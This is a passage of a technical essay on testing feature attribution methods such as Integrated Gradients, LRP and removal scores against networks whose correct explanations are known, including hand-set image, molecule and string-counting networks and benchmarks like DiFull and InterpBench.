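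In the toy picture with 5 orange pixels and 4, 3 and 2 pixels of the other colours, the probability of orange is 0.644. The table shows the probabilities, calculated with the softmax formula, if an unplanned colour adds 2 to the orange count at the position of one orange pixel and subtracts 2 at the position of one grey pixel. These two weights are arbitrary.

| Pixel removed | Replacement | Orange count | Probability of orange |
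|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 0.644 |
| Orange | Grey | 4 | 0.399 |
| Orange | Black | 6 | 0.831 |
| Grey | Grey | 5 | 0.644 |
| Grey | Black | 3 | 0.197 |

Replacing the orange pixel with grey lowers the probability of orange, and replacing the grey pixel with grey changes nothing, as the rule implies. Replacing the orange pixel with black raises the probability of orange, while replacing the irrelevant grey pixel with black makes it much lower. A Deletion test that used black would therefore give a better score to a heatmap that ranked the grey pixel first.

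Zhang and colleagues used black for all three scores because it is the standard choice. Insertion therefore starts from an all-black picture, in which each of the 50,176 pixels disturbs the counts. Inserting any pixel, even an irrelevant grey one, stops the disturbance at that position. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a similar effect for image classifiers in general, where Insertion favours methods that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps because it starts from an unfamiliar image.

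### How well the rankings agree

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by their F1 scores against the ground truth, and again by each removal score. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With n methods and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The table gives the published correlations, and also those that this formula gives for the published ranks.

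| Score | Published, with the effect | Published, without | From the ranks, with the effect | From the ranks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The paper does not explain why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, all three scores agree better with the ground truth when the unseen data effect is absent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal tests are unreliable when this effect is present.

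Eight methods are too few to support precise claims about agreement. The rank correlation between two random orders of eight items has a standard deviation of 1/√7, or about 0.38. Of the rises in the published correlations, only the one for Insertion (0.40) exceeds this, and the other two are 0.14 and 0.16. One or two methods can also largely determine a correlation. With the effect present, IG ranks seventh by F1 and first by Deletion, while IBA ranks second by F1 and last by Deletion. These two methods contribute 72 of the 100 points in the sum of squared rank differences.

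The comparison with and without the unseen data effect also changes which pixels the F1 ranking uses. The ranking with the effect uses only the positive pixels, while the one without it uses all the coloured pixels and ignores signs. The latter puts methods that cannot mark negative pixels at a disadvantage, and IBA drops from second place to last. The published Deletion ranking of the eight methods is the same in both cases, so its correlation with the F1 ranking improves only because the F1 ranking changes.

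The effect may still have been present in the second case. The main text describes it as absent, but the appendix says the colour detector keeps its extra channels and the network remains susceptible. According to the appendix, the experiment shows that using uniform weights in the counting layers does not significantly improve the correlations.

The weights are therefore better evidence against black replacement than the correlations are. They prove that an unplanned colour can reverse the result of a removal, but they don't show how often this changes the ranking of methods.

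IG may have ranked first on Deletion because the method and the test both measured what happens when pixels turn black, if IG used a black baseline, as part of the appendix indicates. They could then agree and both be wrong about the rule. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly notes that for language models, Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting features to zero, should in theory do best on Insertion and Deletion when these measure changes in probability. That advantage would come from the similarity between the method and the test.

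### Disagreement without unseen data

Removal scores and F1 can disagree even if the replacement is grey and the extra channels are gone. Insertion and Deletion use only the order of the attributions, while F1 also depends on their size.

Suppose a picture has 900 orange pixels and 850, 600 and 400 pixels of the other colours. One heatmap gives 1 to half the orange pixels and 0 to everything else. Another gives 1 to 600 grey pixels and 0.9 to all the orange ones. The first heatmap has an F1 score of 0.67 on the positive pixels, and the second has 0.70.

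Deletion ranks the two heatmaps in the opposite order. With the first, orange loses its lead after 50 deletions and its probability collapses (assuming that the softmax receives the raw counts). With the second, the first 600 deletions replace grey with grey, so the collapse comes only after 650. Missing 450 orange pixels lowers the first heatmap's F1 score but barely affects its Deletion score, because the class has changed long before those pixels matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) focuses on this kind of reversal, where one criterion ranks an explanation strictly above another and a second ranks it strictly below.

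Metrics can also disagree because of how they treat signs. DeepSHAP's Sensitivity-N correlation was negative when the unseen data effect was present, probably because of its sign errors. An F1 score that ignores signs does not detect these errors. The Sensitivity-N curves of Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and occlusion also crossed several times, so the ranking of these methods depends on how Zhang and colleagues combined the values for different N.

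On Zhang and colleagues' second task, which uses black-and-white pictures, the correlations were much higher, at 0.94 for Insertion, 0.98 for Deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. Black is the right replacement for removed pixels in this task. But they also had to change the tests, because removing 30 white pixels together leaves the remainder the same. In the adapted tests, they removed one pixel at a time and counted the steps at which the output changed, which they say equals the number of white pixels removed so far. The adapted tests therefore come close to comparing the heatmap with the ground truth directly, so their high correlations are little evidence about the ordinary versions.

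A more direct test is to apply a removal score to the ground truth itself. If a correct explanation does not get the best score, the score must be flawed. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) takes this approach with decision trees, whose rules anyone can read. In the colour counter with grey replacement, the ground truth would get practically the best possible Deletion score, because removing the orange pixels first ends orange's lead as early as possible. With black replacement, the ground truth is not guaranteed to score this well.

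### Fidelity on molecules

Matuszek and colleagues similarly prove that the ground truth gets the best possible fidelity scores on their 14 main graph networks with the readout r₂. In these networks, setting an atom's entries to zero has the same effect as deleting it, and the output is always 0 or 1 when each atom is either fully present or absent. The ground truth contains every atom that belongs to a copy of the motif. Removing all of these atoms leaves no copy, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and Fidelity⁺ is 1. Keeping only these atoms preserves every copy, so the output stays at 1 and Fidelity⁻ is 0.

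The networks were tested on millions of complete molecules, but the proof assumes that they also apply their rules correctly to the fragments left after a removal. This assumption is plausible because the weights respond only to the atoms and bonds that are present.

Perfect fidelity does not show that an explanation is correct. The whole molecule also has a Fidelity⁺ of 1 and a Fidelity⁻ of 0, because removing every atom turns the output off and keeping every atom leaves it on. Researchers therefore measure sparsity too, which is the share of atoms that an explanation leaves out. Matuszek and colleagues prove that if a molecule has only one copy of the motif, the ground truth is the sparsest explanation with a Fidelity⁻ of 0, because the network outputs 0 for any smaller set, which lacks at least one of the motif's atoms.

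This fails when a molecule contains two copies of the motif. For example, pentanedial (O=CH–CH₂–CH₂–CH₂–CH=O) has an aldehyde group at each end. For the Pattern 12 network, each copy of the motif consists of an oxygen, the CH carbon and the neighbouring CH₂ carbon, so only the middle carbon is irrelevant. The table compares five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Atoms | Fidelity⁺ | Fidelity⁻ | Sparsity |
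|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies (the ground truth) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| One copy | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| The two oxygens | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| One copy and the other oxygen | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| The whole molecule | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One copy is enough to keep the output at 1, but removing it doesn't change the output because the other copy remains. Removing the two oxygens breaks both copies, but the oxygens alone do not form a motif. One full copy together with the other oxygen passes both tests and uses two fewer atoms than the ground truth. Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsest explanation can take this form and call it unintuitive. This explanation also treats the two ends of a symmetrical molecule differently, although they have the same role in the network.

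Another of their theorems connects fidelity with the ranking measure they used to compare attribution methods. If a method ranks every motif atom above every other atom, some threshold on its scores will select exactly the ground truth, which has perfect fidelity. Perfect fidelity does not guarantee a perfect ranking, however, because a method that selects the four atoms in the table has perfect fidelity but ranks two motif atoms no higher than the irrelevant carbon. Matuszek and colleagues point out that even with a perfect ranking, someone who does not know the motif may choose the wrong threshold.

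### Repairing the removal

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of input changes that the model learned to handle in training. A model tested on masked text, for example, must have seen masked text during training. By analogy, grey replacement is valid for the colour counter, but black replacement is not. Hao's deletion test on letter patterns met a similar condition without special preparation, because every shortened string was still a valid input.

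This doesn't help much with a network that somebody has already trained without such changes, because retraining could change which features it uses.

*Back to the Baseline* instead looks for a better replacement for removed pixels. It finds that replacements that remove information efficiently also make images unfamiliar to the network sooner, and that filling the gaps with a generative model does not solve this problem. It therefore aims for a reasonable compromise between removing information and keeping images familiar. The colour counter needs no compromise because its designers arranged in advance for grey to remove all information about a pixel's colour while being familiar to the network.

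Other researchers still use Insertion and Deletion but vary the replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the Deletion area from the Insertion area, and uses two kinds of replacement because the result can be sensitive to such choices. Agreement between two replacements is reassuring only if they would not both cause the same error. In the colour counter, R is 1 for every unplanned colour, so two such replacements, say black and white, would disturb the counts in the same way and produce identical scores. A trained network would probably respond differently to black and white, so the comparison would be more informative there, but it could still miss an error common to both.

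Some difficulties would remain even with a valid replacement. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises heatmaps directly for Insertion and then examines the network's internal computation. It says a high Insertion score shows that the pixels kept at each step are enough to produce the output along that particular sequence of pictures. Those pixels may not be all the ones the network uses in the complete picture, just as one aldehyde group is enough for the Pattern 12 network even when the molecule has two.

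## What a failure or a pass shows about trained networks

People want attributions for trained networks. The designer of a hand-set network already knows its rule, so results on hand-set networks are useful mainly for what one can infer from them about trained ones.

### One counterexample is enough

Zhang and colleagues put the logic of their test into a definition. Let F be a class of models, A an attribution method and D a dataset, and let M measure how faithful the method's scores are for a given model. The method has (γ, F)-model-agnostic faithfulness if

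M(A(f, D), f, D) ≥ γ for every model f in F.

They use the F1 score for M and 0.5 for γ. The definition is fairly lenient, since a method may score much higher on some models than on others as long as its score never falls below γ.

If a method scores below γ on a single network, that refutes the claim that it scores at least γ on every network in any class containing that one. A pass does not prove such a general claim, because the method could still fail on another network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that an evaluation based only on designed networks might be biased, so they offer the colour counter as a sanity check.

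The argument is valid, but how much a failure matters depends on F. As written, the definition allows F to contain any function from one list of numbers to another, and a counterexample in a class that wide would be unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues mean a narrower class, networks of conventional design and size, and say "the main challenge" is building a model that belongs to it. As evidence that their model does, they compare a version with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters to ResNet-8, a small standard image network with 10 layers and 1,227,594 parameters.

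The colour counter's architecture places it in F, but F includes every possible setting of the weights, and training on photographs reaches only a small part of these settings. Let T be the set of networks that training produces. Since T lies inside F, a method that was faithful for every network in F would also be faithful for every network in T. But a method can fail on the colour counter and still be faithful for every network in T. The number of layers and parameters doesn't show whether the colour counter resembles a trained network, because a network can have a million parameters and compute something trivial. The last block of the colour counter, for example, passes four numbers on unchanged.

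A failure shows that a method does not work on every convolutional network. This removes one reason to trust the method's heatmap for a particular trained network, but does not prove that the heatmap is wrong.

The definition also treats a method's settings as part of A, so IG with a black baseline and IG with the grey baseline are different methods. On the colour counter, one failed and the other passed. "IG with the correct baseline" describes a method only if somebody can say what the correct baseline is for each network in F. Nobody can do this for trained networks, so we cannot answer the failure by saying that IG with the correct baseline is still unrefuted.

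### Easier in some ways, harder in others

Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for applying the results to trained networks. They argue that a method that isn't faithful in a controlled environment can be unreliable in practice. This would be persuasive if hand-set networks were easier to explain than trained ones in every way that matters, but they are easier in some ways and harder in others.

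| Property of hand-set networks | Attribution is harder for | Attribution is easier for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact detectors | Gradient methods, and IG with few integration points | Methods that near misses would otherwise mislead |
| Sparse weights | PGExplainer, and IG where features cancel | IG where irrelevant features have no route to the output |
| Extreme saturation | Saliency, gradient × input, LRP | – |
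| Scripted behaviour on odd inputs | Methods with an unsuitable baseline, if the script includes a disturbance | Removal methods, if the rule still holds after a removal |
| One feature per unit | – | Methods that pass scores back through the layers |

The orange detector responds to one shade out of about 16.8 million. A trained network has to recognise an orange in sunlight and in shadow, so its units presumably respond to a range of shades. A wider response would make a large difference to IG. If the detector's response faded out over a total colour distance of 100 instead of 1, it would cover the last 28% of the path from grey to orange instead of the last 0.28%. About 14 of 50 evenly spaced integration points would then fall in that part of the path, compared with possibly none for the original detector.

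The evidence is mixed on whether sparse hand-set weights make attribution easier or harder than trained weights do. The strict conditions on messages in the molecule networks keep most irrelevant atoms out of the calculation, and Matuszek and colleagues suspect that IG's errors could be worse in graph networks that let more of them contribute. Lee and colleagues, however, measured about three times as much error for IG on a small hand-set network with cancelling features as on networks trained for the same task. PGExplainer does poorly on the molecule networks because so many atoms end with all their values at zero. Matuszek and colleagues think trained graph networks might cause it similar trouble through oversmoothing, in which the values of different nodes become more alike as layers are added.

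Trained networks saturate too, though usually less. When a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.99, the softmax slope with respect to that class's score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which is small but large enough for a gradient method to use. The colour counter's winning probability can be so close to 1 that the slope is practically zero.

The colour counter's response to unfamiliar colours is a design choice. The disturbance is as strong for a colour that differs from orange by one step of green as it is for bright purple, whereas in a trained network a slightly unfamiliar shade would presumably cause only a slight disturbance. The failure of IG with a black baseline shows that unfamiliar inputs can ruin a heatmap, but the size of the effect depends on how strong the designers made the disturbance.

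All these networks also give each unit a single meaning, such as "orange here" or "an a has occurred". In a trained network, one unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs' ears and car wheels. If a picture contains both, a method that passes scores back through this unit, such as LRP or DeepSHAP, could give the wheel credit that belongs to the ear. Occlusion doesn't use individual units, so it should be less affected. LRP and DeepSHAP may therefore be less accurate on trained networks than the hand-set tests suggest.

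Finally, a hand-set network follows a rule that somebody thought of. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the text and the possible answers, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Hardly anyone would design a network to choose an answer without seeing the question, so networks built from sensible rules will leave out much of what training produces.

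Hand-set networks are unusually hard for attribution methods in some ways and unusually easy in others. A failure is most worrying when the unusually hard properties did not cause it, and a pass is least reassuring when the method benefited from the unusually easy ones.

### Evidence that trained networks behave similarly

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs. They show sample heatmaps from VGG16 next to those from the colour counter. DeepSHAP again mixed positive and negative scores on neighbouring pixels of similar colour. LIME's heatmap again depended on how the picture was divided into patches, and IG highlighted different objects when the baseline changed.

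These examples support some of the findings better than others. The heatmaps for LIME and IG change with the settings while the network and the picture stay the same. Even without ground truth, this shows that the heatmaps can't all be correct answers to the same question. The DeepSHAP example is weaker because mixed signs may be right. Image networks commonly contain edge detectors, which subtract the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour, so the two pixels have opposite effects on the output even if their colours are similar. The colour counter's weights rule this out, but nobody knows whether VGG16's do, and Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which pixels the network uses. They also give no numerical results for VGG16, so readers have to judge a few pictures by eye, a practice that tests with ground truth were meant to replace.

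There is better evidence that trained networks learn counters like Hao's. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained small LSTMs, with ten cells each, to recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Their plots of the cell states show that training alone had clearly turned some cells into counters, which rose with each a and fell with each b. For strings of a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, the LSTM learned to use two counters, the textbook solution.

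The learned counters are less exact than the hand-set ones. An LSTM trained on strings of up to 100 a's and 100 b's worked well up to 256 of each. Beyond that, it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one b too many. Weiss and colleagues attribute these errors to gates that were not fully saturated, so a cell might rise by 0.99 for each a but fall by only 0.98 for each b, and the small differences add up.

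This matters for the blank heatmaps that Hao obtained from LRP, which occurred when a counter returned almost exactly to zero. With steps of 0.99 and −0.98, the counter would stand at 0.01 after ab, and under LRP's safeguard formula the two letters would keep about 0.01/0.011, or 91%, of their scores. Trained LSTMs thus resemble Hao's leakier networks, in which LRP seldom left blanks. This is a prediction, because Weiss and colleagues did not run any attribution methods and mention these steps only as an example. But it suggests that trained LSTMs largely avoid this failure, even though they share the mechanism behind it.

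The same experiments show that architecture matters. Weiss and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, on the same strings. The GRUs developed no clear counters and reached 87.0% accuracy on random test strings with a's and b's, against 100% for the LSTM. A result for a hand-set counter would therefore be a poor guide to a GRU, even one trained for a counting task. It may also be a poor guide to an LSTM trained on ordinary text, since the networks in these experiments processed only strings of two or three different letters.

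### Whether, why and how often

Matuszek and colleagues claim less for their graph networks than Zhang and colleagues do for the colour counter. Their tests show that a failure can occur and help to explain why, but they consider it an open question how often it occurs in trained graph networks. They also don't claim that every failure they found must occur in other architectures.

IG misranked atoms in 15% of the molecules with Pattern 4, but that rate is for one network and doesn't estimate the chance that IG fails on a trained graph network. Its errors on three of the 14 motifs don't estimate that chance either, because Matuszek and colleagues picked the motifs by hand. To estimate how often IG fails on trained networks, a researcher would need a fair sample of them and the correct scores for each, which nobody has.

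For similar reasons, Matuszek and colleagues strongly advise against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard or to declare one method better than another. They say that even if IG were right about 99.99% of molecules, the point would be to study the other 0.01%. In their results, saliency did well with one readout and no better than chance with the other, so a ranking would mislead. But their paper includes tables of averages for all seven methods and describes IG as the most successful, and many readers will treat those tables as a leaderboard.

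Knowing the cause of a failure is more useful than knowing a method's rank, because a user can look for the same cause in a trained network. The next table lists some causes from the hand-set tests and a check for each.

| Failure on a hand-set network | Cause | Check on a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| IG gives blank or inflated scores | Integration points miss or overcount a short stretch of the path | Do the scores add up to the change in output? |
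| IG scores the background | The network responds to the baseline as an unfamiliar input | Does the heatmap change with the baseline? |
| IG scores an atom outside the motif | The atom has an effect only partway along the path | Does the output change when this feature alone moves from its baseline value to its real one? |
| LRP leaves the start of a string blank | A counter returns to zero | How close do the cell states come to zero? |
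| GNNExplainer scores all atoms equally | The starting mask probably switches the network off | Is the gradient zero at the starting mask? |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the first check. Matuszek and colleagues used the third check on a molecule with Pattern 5, and the output never changed as they moved the suspect carbon between its two values. The other checks follow from the causes, and nobody seems to have established how well they work in practice.

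None of these checks is conclusive. The third would also rule out features that matter but have a substitute, like either smoke detector when both are on. A user who finds no effect knows that the feature isn't necessary for this output, but still has to decide whether a high score for it is acceptable.

Hao is more pessimistic. Most methods did better on the counter networks than on the networks that simulate automata, and users don't know what a trained network computes, so Hao concludes that it is impossible to determine whether an attribution method suits it. That conclusion is too strong, because Weiss and colleagues found out what their LSTMs computed by plotting ten numbers over time. This would be much harder for a large network, but a user who wants to know whether one particular cause is present doesn't have to understand the whole network.

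### Networks built to mislead

Ju and colleagues raise an older objection to arguments from specially built models, which they direct at two attacks on attribution methods. In one attack, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to recognise inputs that an attribution method had altered. They sent real inputs to the model that made the predictions and altered inputs to a different model. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all work by altering inputs, so they ended up describing the different model. In the other attack, Junlin Wang and colleagues (2020) added an extra network to a language model. The extra network gave the same output for every class, so it never changed a prediction, but its large gradients at chosen words outweighed those of the real model.

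Ju and colleagues reply that these attacks work only on people who use attribution methods without looking at the model. They argue that a neural network is called a black box because its calculation is too complicated to follow, not because anyone has hidden it. Users can look at the structure, and those who do would notice the extra parts.

They don't discuss hand-set test networks, but the objection applies to some of them. The colour counter's extra channels work much like Slack and colleagues' classifier, since they detect unfamiliar colours and change the network's behaviour when they find one. Matuszek and colleagues deliberately built a network to spread IG's scores over irrelevant atoms. Anyone who read its weights would see four layers that only pass features on.

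Many of the failures, though, occurred in networks that nobody had designed to mislead. Hao chose a counter because it is the obvious way to compare numbers of letters, and LRP's blanks were a side effect. IG's errors on Pattern 4 came from a unit that Matuszek and colleagues needed for the network to correctly handle nitrogens with four neighbours. They had to work backwards from the wrong scores to find this cause.

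A user can also learn only a limited amount from reading a trained network's structure. A diagram of the layers would show a separate branch for altered inputs, but not redundant calculations spread over thousands of learned weights. Someone who understood the network well enough to foresee every misleading score would have little need for the scores, just as nobody needs a heatmap for a linear model, an example Ju and colleagues give.

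Still, partial knowledge of a network can help a great deal. Zhang and colleagues knew that the colour counter treats grey as empty, so they chose grey as the baseline, which turned two failures into passes. Ju and colleagues recommend using partial knowledge in this way. The objection is best taken as a reason to distrust any test that gives a method less information than a careful user would have.

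This isn't a reason to go back to testing methods on trained networks alone. Ju and colleagues also compared three attribution methods on a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures the change in output. Marg averages over likely replacements for the word, and HEDGE covers the other words with padding. The researchers scored the methods with removal tests, where higher scores are better, and varied only how the test altered the text.

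| How the test alters the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Covers words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method ranked first in the test that most resembled it. We don't know what rule a trained network follows, so we can't tell which of the three tests, if any, ranked the methods correctly.

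### A limit for a whole family of methods

A hand-set network refutes a general claim by example. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, instead prove a negative result for many methods at once. In the worst case, someone who uses scores from these methods to infer how a model behaves can do no better than random guessing. The result covers any method that is complete (its scores add up to the change in output) and linear (its scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each), including IG and SHAP. It also requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, according to the paper's 2022 preprint.

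Two networks with a single input show how this can happen:

f(x) = x/2

g(x) = 1.5x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1).

Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 2. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 2, f is rising at a rate of ½, while g peaked at x = 1 and is falling at a rate of ½. You therefore can't tell from the score whether a slightly larger x would raise the output. Always answering yes is right for f and wrong for g, and no rule based on the score alone can do better than chance on both.

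Linearity extends the problem to many inputs. When a network adds up a separate function of each input, IG and SHAP score each input as if its function stood alone, so any of these functions could be like f or like g without changing the scores. The example also needs a baseline some distance from the real input. With a baseline of 1.99, the change in output would be positive for f and negative for g, so the scores would differ.

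The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It gives the correct answer to this question, with ½ for f and −½ for g, although saliency often ranked last in the hand-set tests.

Like a failure on a hand-set network, the theorem concerns the worst case. It proves that a rich class contains networks on which the user fails, but not how many of the networks in T are like this. A user who knows more can sometimes rule these networks out. For example, a user who knew that the output never falls as x rises could exclude g. The theorem is therefore compatible with IG's near-perfect results on molecules, where the task was to identify which atoms belong to the motif and the results covered 14 particular networks rather than a whole class.

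### Trained weights with a partly known answer

Some researchers have tried to keep trained weights while making part of the correct attribution certain. The clearest example for images is DiFull ("fully disconnected"), a setting that Rao and colleagues built from VGG19 and ResNet152, two large networks trained on ImageNet. Each of the four photographs in a grid goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classification layers, so only one photograph can affect a given output.

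A heatmap's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the connected photograph. A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence, and computed 2,000 heatmaps for each method.

The gradient, gradient × input, IG, guided backpropagation and LRP all came close to a perfect score. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM marked both photographs that shared a class, whether or not they were connected. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and averages the results, did poorly. It credits a pixel in a disconnected photograph whenever the same random mask also covers or reveals pixels that matter.

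The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the gradient of the output with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Saliency, gradient × input and IG therefore cannot assign that pixel any attribution, however they treat the connected ones. Occlusion also passes because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. When Rao and colleagues applied these gradient methods to the pixels of ordinary grids, without the cuts, most of the methods spread their attribution almost evenly over the four photographs. This might be an error, but it might also be correct, because all four photographs can then influence the output.

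LRP's pass is less secure because, as Rao and colleagues note, someone could build another network that computes the same function but in which LRP assigns relevance to a disconnected photograph.

Grad-CAM does fail this test, but the cause of the failure limits which trained networks it applies to. Grad-CAM gives each activation map one weight, the average of the gradient over all positions. In a disconnected grid, the gradient is zero in three quarters of the positions, but the average isn't zero, and Grad-CAM applies it everywhere. A map that responds to butterflies is therefore highlighted at both butterflies. Many image networks instead average each map over the whole picture before a final linear step. The gradient is then the same at every position, both butterflies raise the score, and Grad-CAM would be right to mark both. The error could still occur without rewiring in networks whose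 last layers treat positions differently.

Rao and colleagues concede that a fully disconnected grid is artificial and doesn't occur in typical networks. They also tested DiPart, in which each photograph keeps its own classification step but the convolutional layers can use information from slightly across the borders, and got similar results. Because DiPart still classifies each photograph separately, it doesn't show how Grad-CAM would perform on a network that pools the whole picture.

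*Tracr*'s developers suggest several uses for their compiler's transformers besides testing interpretability tools. Researchers could replace a component of a trained model with a compiled one to check whether they have understood it, or use compiled models to study a phenomenon from real networks in isolation. The developers acknowledge that compiled transformers are limited in expressiveness, efficiency and realism, and say that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model this way. Because the compiler chooses every weight, these networks raise the same doubts as networks with weights set by hand.

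The networks in *InterpBench* (2024) are closer to ordinary trained networks. Training sets their weights, but it also forces them to do the calculation in the intended way. The collection contains 85 transformers that learned to carry out the programs of Tracr networks, and one that learned a simplified version of a circuit that researchers believe they have found in the language model GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name.

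To check this, the developers run the network on two inputs, copy one component's output from the second run into the first, and see whether the final output changes as the known circuit predicts. They do the same with components outside the circuit, where the swap should not change the final output. They train every network until it passes both checks on 100% of the validation data.

That is much stronger evidence than ordinary accuracy, which can be high even if the network uses a shortcut instead of the intended calculation. But it is less certain than setting the weights by hand. The checks cover only a sample of inputs, and for networks that output a number, a change of less than 0.05 counts as no change, so components outside the circuit may have a small influence. IG would also evaluate the network on blends of a blank and a real input, which the checks may not have covered. And because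 the training forces the network towards a chosen circuit, the resulting weights may differ from those that ordinary training would produce.

*InterpBench* tests methods that look for circuits inside a network, but its networks would also suit a test of input attribution. Each of the 85 trained networks has a compiled counterpart that runs the same program. A researcher could run an attribution method on both versions and compare the scores with what the program uses. If the method failed only on the compiled version, the exact, sparse weights would be the likely cause. If it failed on both, the failure would be harder to attribute to hand-set weights.
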